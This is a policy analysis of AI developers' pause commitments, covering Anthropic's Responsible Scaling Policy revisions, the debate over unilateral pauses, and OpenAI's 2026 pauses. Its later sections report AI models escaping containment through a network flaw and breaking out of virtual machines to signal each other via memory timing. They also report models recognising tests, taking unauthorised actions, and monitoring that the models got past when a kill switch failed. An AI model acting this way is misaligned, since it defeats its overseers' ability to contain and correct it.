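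Penalties work best when they apply automatically. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a country hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a developer forfeits a deposit if it races while its rival slows. Any deposit worth more than 1 makes slowing the best response to a rival that slows. But governments have little experience with such arrangements, and the deposit would have to grow with the prize.

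An easier way to make a promise believable is to stake a reputation on it. A company can publicly commit to testing its models, for example, so that customers and staff will notice if it stops. Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would restrain a country about to dominate the world. American voters who gained from a broken promise to an adversary might not punish the leader who broke it, and other countries' disapproval matters less to a country that no longer needs them.

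Sunk costs are payments that a developer makes whether or not it later keeps its promise. Imbrie and colleagues' examples include large investments in AI testing facilities. Such spending can show that a developer takes safety seriously, but Patell and Guest argue that it is poor evidence of restraint when the prize is overwhelming power. A deceiver would spend the money too, since it has even more to gain from winning others' trust. The same is true of costs that a developer will have to pay later regardless of what it does. Imbrie and colleagues put tools for tracking AI chip use in this group, but these tools would be useful mainly for letting others check what the chips are doing.

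Penalties and reputation depend on outside verification, because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about. But Imbrie and colleagues warn that openness can conflict with privacy and security. A company that lets inspectors see everything may expose the methods its rivals want to copy.

Others don't need to trust a developer that is unable to break its promise. Replacing AI chips with ones that cannot train models would nearly achieve this, at least until somebody rebuilds the old kind. Patell and Guest consider building a guarantee into the AI itself, for example by making a system that reliably refuses to help attack another country. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals that reliable. Outsiders would also have to know that there was no secret second system, and that the first wouldn't help build a successor without the guarantee.

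### Promises with conditions

A binding promise can require different actions in different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed notes that a rule can set out in advance how policymakers will respond to different events. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky applies this idea to AI through "if-then commitments". Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place.

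His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model whose advice could give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer may then deploy the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when early signs of this ability appear.

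Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would involve releasing real weapons. Developers can instead set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be harmless. A cautious developer would therefore act before it was sure that the model had reached the tripwire.

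Conditional commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets protection by then, and someone who expects none gives up little beyond the cost of testing. But developers also have to agree on when the condition has been met, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A promise to pause when a model passes a named test is therefore easier to enforce than one to pause when it becomes "too dangerous".

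A developer can also promise to slow down only if its rivals do, which avoids the worst outcome in both games, where it slows down alone. But if everyone makes the same promise, each may wait for someone else to go first, so they also need a common starting date and a way to check on one another. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing, but that is weaker than a promise to slow down by a given amount once its rivals agree.

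Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that would release a developer if a rival without similar commitments was close to building more capable models. This protects careful companies from falling behind reckless ones. But leading developers are often only months apart, so a company that judged for itself what counted as "close" could use the clause at almost any time. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation, and probably international coordination, will have to replace them.

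### Binding oneself to the wrong rule

The measures that make a promise believable also make it hard to correct. Karnofsky writes that many of today's tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that the most serious risks may be ones nobody has yet considered. Numerical limits can go out of date just as fast, and Aguirre's limit on training computation probably has.

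Suppose a firm rule is worth 10 if it still makes sense when it takes effect, and −8 if it doesn't. A loose promise, which the developer can rewrite at will, is worth 3 either way because rivals hardly believe it. The firm rule is better only if it has at least a 61% chance of still making sense. A developer might reasonably make a firm rule to admit inspectors, which will probably be useful whatever happens, while keeping more freedom to change which capability triggers a pause.

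The most permanent commitments carry the greatest risk. Patell and Guest point out that an AI system able to pass a guarantee on to all its successors would have to resist people's attempts to change that part of its goals. Developers normally want to be able to change an AI's goals so that they can correct a dangerous mistake. The same technology could also make a foolish or malicious principle permanent.

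A promise can include a procedure for revising it, such as a notice period or the consent of an outside body. If the developer can change the promise alone and at once, time inconsistency returns, because the developer has the most incentive to find a flaw in the rule just before following it becomes burdensome. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the developer had learned something new or no longer wanted to follow the rule.

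## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having paused under it. Anthropic says the rule had turned out to be a bad one, while critics point out that it was about to become expensive to keep. Both may be right, but because Anthropic could change the promise on its own, outsiders have to judge its motives from its arguments and its record.

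### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind at any AI company. Karnofsky had developed the idea with METR in 2023, and it took the if-then form that he later described for the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Before a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

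Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels, which cover more dangerous models, largely undefined. It expected that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by foreign states, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

Anthropic didn't follow every detail of the policy even in the first year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the added risk to be minimal, and in the second version it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval was probably sensible, because rushed tests are worse, but Anthropic was judging its own breach and rewriting the rule it had broken.

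### A wider way out

The policy always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, contrast this with the second version, from October 2024. That version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger if a rival already posed a serious risk to the world. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

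This exception was much broader, because competitors with weaker safeguards are normal in a race, while a developer on the verge of destroying the world may never appear. OpenAI added a similar provision to its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its requirements, after confirming that the risk had changed and saying so publicly. When several companies have clauses like these, one careless developer can release all of them from their commitments.

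Anthropic also adjusted the policy as its models approached ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier exception had covered only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. Anthropic reasoned that people who wanted help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards that month, so it didn't need to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

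### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe much more likely |
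| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply such safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case to a higher standard, against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotaging important work that people have entrusted to AI | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong case that the models won't do this |
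| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test the models' alignment | Protect the models even from leading states and the company's own chief executive, and show that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding protections, especially those against theft of model weights by a state, into recommendations. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

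An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The next table compares what the three versions require if Anthropic has such a model but lacks adequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
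| All those with similar models have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| None will have a similar model soon | Pause | Pause | Delay while it has a significant lead |
| One is ahead or close behind with weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May continue if it acknowledges the overall risk | May continue |
| It can't tell | Pause | Pause | May continue |

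The last row may matter most. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide which situation it is in, and companies keep their strongest models and safeguards secret. Uncertainty about rivals was a reason to stop under the old policy, but the company is now free to continue despite it.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the total risk from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk but continues partly because its rivals would anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

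Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades itself, but it doesn't have to delay a model if it misses one. One goal was to launch experimental projects to protect its models from the world's best attackers, and the company reported in April that it had launched them. Another is to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them.

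### Karnofsky's case for the change

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes much of the responsibility for the new policy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. He writes that he never meant such policies to make one company pause while others raced, and concedes that Anthropic let people think otherwise.

Karnofsky's main argument is that rigid rules don't work as intended, a risk he had already raised in his 2024 primer. ASL-3, for example, concentrated effort on preventing theft of the model weights, and he worries that broader, duller security work suffered. The next levels would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that triggered those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without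 pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could either pursue solutions that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that it had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company loses 100 points by admitting that it crossed a threshold, because it must then pause. If it denies this, it loses 40 points if outsiders find out, which happens half the time. It loses only 20 points on average by denying, so denial is the better choice. If an admission instead leads only to a frank report that loses the company 5 points, it is better off being honest. The drawback is that an admission no longer forces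 the company to pause.

Karnofsky's third argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone". Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests couldn't establish whether someone could use a model to make a weapon. By the time researchers finished longer studies, companies had released stronger models. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

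This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would persuade anyone, but a weaker reason to continue. If nobody can show for years whether a model is safe, requiring proof of safety before continuing would lead to a very long pause, while requiring proof of danger before stopping would lead to no pause. The grey zone doesn't determine which rule is better, because that depends on how bad the danger would be.

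Karnofsky also thinks people are wrong to describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, and has written privately about when it might make sense, but he has little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances in advance.

### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with weapons, largely because the policy required strong protection. Engineers, sales staff and outside partners then had to keep them running despite complaints from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky thinks this would not have happened without a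 public target that everyone in the company knew about.

He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a five-kilometre runner will probably go faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The Roadmap is based on this idea. He also values Anthropic's written safety case, published with ASL-3, because staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

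Oliver Habryka, replying to Karnofsky, doubts that the main achievement matters much. He believes any model can still be jailbroken with about ten hours of effort, which would barely delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. However, he says he has spent only about five hours on the question.

The effects outside Anthropic are easier to see. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them in their AI laws. However, these laws mostly require companies to write and publish safety plans. Karnofsky acknowledges that governments haven't come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions.

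### A broken promise

Mowshowitz agrees Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He also says almost nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once promised to. He objects that people relied on the promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When one critic said the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

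Anthropic gained from the stronger impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, says the company and its staff used it to dismiss objections, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this but accepts that the policy's first version and many employees' statements made the promise sound far more "ironclad" than it was. He includes himself among those who showed poor judgment. Anthropic's case resembles the example of a company that avoids regulation by promising to pause and later saves money by breaking the promise, although Thomas believes the policy was meant to encourage regulation.

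Public anger was also the main way of enforcing the promise. Karnofsky wishes that people would judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. Mowshowitz replies that a promise does little to bind you if nobody resents you for breaking it. He now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and objects that Anthropic still uses the word "committed".

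Others defended the change. Dalrymple, the British research director, argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement, but such an agreement was no longer plausible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead". But seven months later, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic's judgment that others wouldn't cooperate may have been correct in February, but it soon went out of date, as Karnofsky says fixed rules do.

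### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options:

- Keep the promise and pause when necessary. The company would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the promise but use the escape clause. The company would then have an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot.
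- Drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures.

They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise, because they already doubted it would ever pause and want it to be honest about this. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report in which it admits to high risk won't cause the same alarm. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

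The three options leave out a smaller promise to pause. For example, Anthropic could have promised a delay of fixed length that it could sustain even if its rivals carried on. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

### The threshold arrives

The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to define. Before February, the lower of two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which the company was finding increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set two ways to cross it. Either AI could replace all of the company's research scientists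 and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic would "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. In the second case, automation also had to plausibly explain much of the increase.

An external review by METR (2026) had already found in May that the assessment of this risk in Anthropic's first Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

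On 5 November, METR published a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Their estimate that progress has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

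Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the acceleration mainly to the use of AI, not to faster growth in computing power. On average, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these informal polls very little weight because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this.

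METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This counts against the hope that the company would describe its risks frankly once it no longer had to pause. But the investigation shows that giving outsiders access can expose such problems, although Anthropic's redactions still keep readers from checking most of the findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

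The estimate of 1.9 has such a wide margin that it is unclear whether progress has actually doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had. The words "or expect" in the threshold were decisive, because Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

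The old promise would therefore probably have taken effect within nine months of its withdrawal. People generally understood the old version of this threshold to require protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without something close to a pause. The company would have had to pause, use its escape clause or argue that it hadn't crossed the threshold. With the promise withdrawn, it could admit to crossing the threshold and continue. This fits both Karnofsky's prediction that companies will be more honest about thresholds when less depends on them and his critics' fear that crossing one would then have no consequences. The conditional promise to delay now applies to Anthropic's highly capable models, but only if the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that its rivals have adequate safeguards.

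Some of the public anger came months later, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and its organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Such criticism may make it harder for Anthropic to recruit people who care about safety, but it can't restore the promise.

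### Who could hold Anthropic to a promise

Two groups have more power over Anthropic than its ordinary shareholders. According to Fortune's October report on the listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

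This structure would protect a decision to pause, because investors who lost money couldn't replace most of the directors or outvote the founders. It does much less to make Anthropic pause. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's case for going ahead is good enough. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if comparisons with rivals play a major part in the decision to continue. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers.

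The Trust could elect new directors if the board abandoned a promise, but it can't veto the change. Its powers have no end date, though the company's rules allow for amendments. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Requiring the Trust's consent before Anthropic weakened its policy would make future promises more credible. This veto would work better for simple duties, such as admitting outside reviewers, than for detailed technical rules.

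## Should one company stop first?

Anthropic withdrew its promise largely because it expected to fall behind if it paused alone. Some critics of the industry want a company to stop anyway. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, argued against them in a post called "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which contains three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whatever their job and however their company compares with its rivals. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on. Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race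 then continues.

Alexander doesn't oppose pauses in general. In March, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* made fun of people who hear every proposal for a mutual pause as a call for America to stop alone. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

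### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander doubts that there will be an international agreement. Without one, a great deal depends on which companies are in front when AI becomes dangerous. He therefore wants to keep a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises its steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race now, to widen their lead over less careful rivals.
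2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

A company that stops today gives up the lead this plan depends on. If it never restarts, the developers who remain are the ones who worry least. If its safety-minded staff quit, fewer people are left to do the work in step 3. Like Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause, Plan C is appealing because researchers can learn more once they have the dangerous system to study. A month of lead may therefore be worth much more at the end of the race than now.

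The argument is older than Alexander's post. In the 2023 forum discussion *AI pause will likely backfire*, one contributor called a unilateral halt "not credible without assurances". Alexander goes further and thinks SURA would make even an international deal less likely.

Alexander's case depends on Plan C having a good chance of success. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall risk of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka answers that it is "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone who agrees with Habryka has much less to lose by stopping.

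Buterin objects that any developer can reason this way. An American entrepreneur who wants his country to dominate AI and a researcher who wants to protect humanity both conclude that the good side must accelerate. If every company believes it is the good side, they all race. Alexander replies that he would always try to strike a bargain first, but accepts that the safety-minded companies may not reach one. That risk is a serious weakness, because step 2 requires rivals to agree when AGI is close, which is when the repeated games in the RAND report stop supporting cooperation.

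### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander admits this late in his post. Mowshowitz also thinks few people hold the full SURA position. Irving defends a more limited plan.

One leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or also small experiments meant to make models more capable. It bases its definition of capability research on how its teams and projects are already organised, so it can start without negotiating one. It then works with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it one they could follow too. Its capability researchers move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company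 resumes training.

Resuming makes a failed attempt much cheaper. Let K be the chance of a good outcome if the company keeps racing, J the chance if its rivals join the pause, and F the chance if it stops and they don't. Stopping is worthwhile if the rivals' chance of joining is above

(K − F)/(J − F).

The table applies this to two people. The optimist's 90% and 75% come from Alexander's estimates for a very good Plan C and for the world as a whole. The other numbers are invented.

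| | Optimist about Plan C | Pessimist about Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome if the company keeps racing | 90% | 20% |
| If rivals join the pause | 95% | 70% |
| If nobody joins and the company never restarts | 75% | 10% |
| If nobody joins and the company resumes | 87% | 18% |
| Chance of joining that justifies stopping for good | 75% | 17% |
| Chance of joining that justifies a pause with resumption | 38% | 4% |

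The pessimist should try Irving's pause even if it will almost certainly fail. The optimist should try it only if the odds of success are fairly good, though they need to be only about half as good as for a permanent stop.

However, the promise to resume may make the pause less persuasive, because rivals who know that the company will restart in three months can wait. If a permanent stop had an 80% chance of getting rivals to join and a temporary one had only a 30% chance, the optimist should prefer the permanent stop. Irving's plan works best if rivals already want to pause and are mainly afraid of being exploited, as in a stag hunt. It works badly if they would be glad to see a competitor stop, as Karnofsky expects some companies near the frontier would be.

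### Promising to pause if the others do

A promise to stop only if rivals also stop seems easier to ask for. A company willing to stop alone would presumably also stop if its rivals did, and many companies that would never stop alone might accept the condition. In *Special Report*, Shapira replays a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined. Hassabis said "I think so", but added that the coordination would be hard.

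Irving denies that conditional promises are simply easier to obtain. A company that pauses alone needs to know only what it is doing itself, while one with a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

Suppose four companies each promise to stay stopped as long as the other three do. All four stop, but each has only an 80% chance of recognising that a particular rival has stopped. If these judgments are independent, any one company recognises all three stops 51% of the time, and all four companies do so only 7% of the time. The other 93% of the time, at least one company restarts.

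A company can also make its pledge depend on a condition that it never expects to be met. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Irving's plan doesn't remove this ambiguity. The company still has to judge whether anyone has followed it before deciding to resume, and by then it will be losing ground and will want to conclude that no one has. But a company that can't tell what its rivals are doing keeps racing under a conditional promise, while under Irving's plan it has already stopped and needs a reason to start again.

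### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026, though neither pause was an attempt to carry out Irving's plan. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy.

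OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

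OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to stop the activity.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. With a fixed budget, OpenAI could do only about 83% as much of that work. If research slowed in proportion, the company would lose two months a year, more than both of its pauses together. Research probably depends less directly on this one kind of computing, but permanent safeguards can slow a company more than a short pause does.

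Astra was on the market by 11 September, and it was so popular that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, about half the time, Astra recognised that researchers were testing it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause had improved how OpenAI contained models inside the company, but it hadn't settled whether Astra was aligned.

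### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model that was stuck on a search task during training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach the internet and consult a public chatbot. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). That was five times the half hour that the August rules gave staff to rule out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

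This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable systems for eleven days. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent in finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

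Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its defences. They broke out of the virtual machines that were supposed to confine them and passed information to one another by timing a processor's memory. They also found weaknesses in almost all of the internal services that the company had left with limited internet connections after the July incident, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

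OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of part of the web, with no live connection. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic at first appeared to reject OpenAI's example. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, days before the August announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

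About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, attributes the pause to two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The pause was already over, so it had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own. The risk report's view that a stop was unnecessary is hard to reconcile with this pause, unless the pause was narrower than that stop would have been.

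OpenAI may not have influenced Anthropic's decision to pause. Anthropic had its own incidents, and an anonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI credited the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for both pauses. Anthropic also restricted internet access for its most capable models two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar change.

These events support Irving's claim about ambiguous evidence. Suppose Anthropic had promised in July to pause if OpenAI did. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only afterwards. Its largest run was still on hold, but it was training smaller models and preparing to release Astra. Anthropic could have argued in good faith either that the condition had been met or that it hadn't.

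Anthropic's six-week delay in November is closer to a voluntary stop. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights. But he doesn't present it as a response to OpenAI or make its length depend on what rivals do. Competition in products hardly slowed. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and was three points behind on another.

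### From weeks to months

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable research at short notice and still be near the front two months later. But they don't test the claim that Alexander and Irving dispute, because OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and could resume when it finished, whatever its rivals were doing. A strategic pause is meant to change what rivals and governments do, or to give researchers time to solve alignment, and it might have to last many months.

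How much a company would lose by pausing longer depends first on the size of its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead and nearly half of a three-month one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead. The overhang that worries Bostrom and Carlsmith could help the company catch up after a pause, but it would also reduce the time the pause gained for safety.

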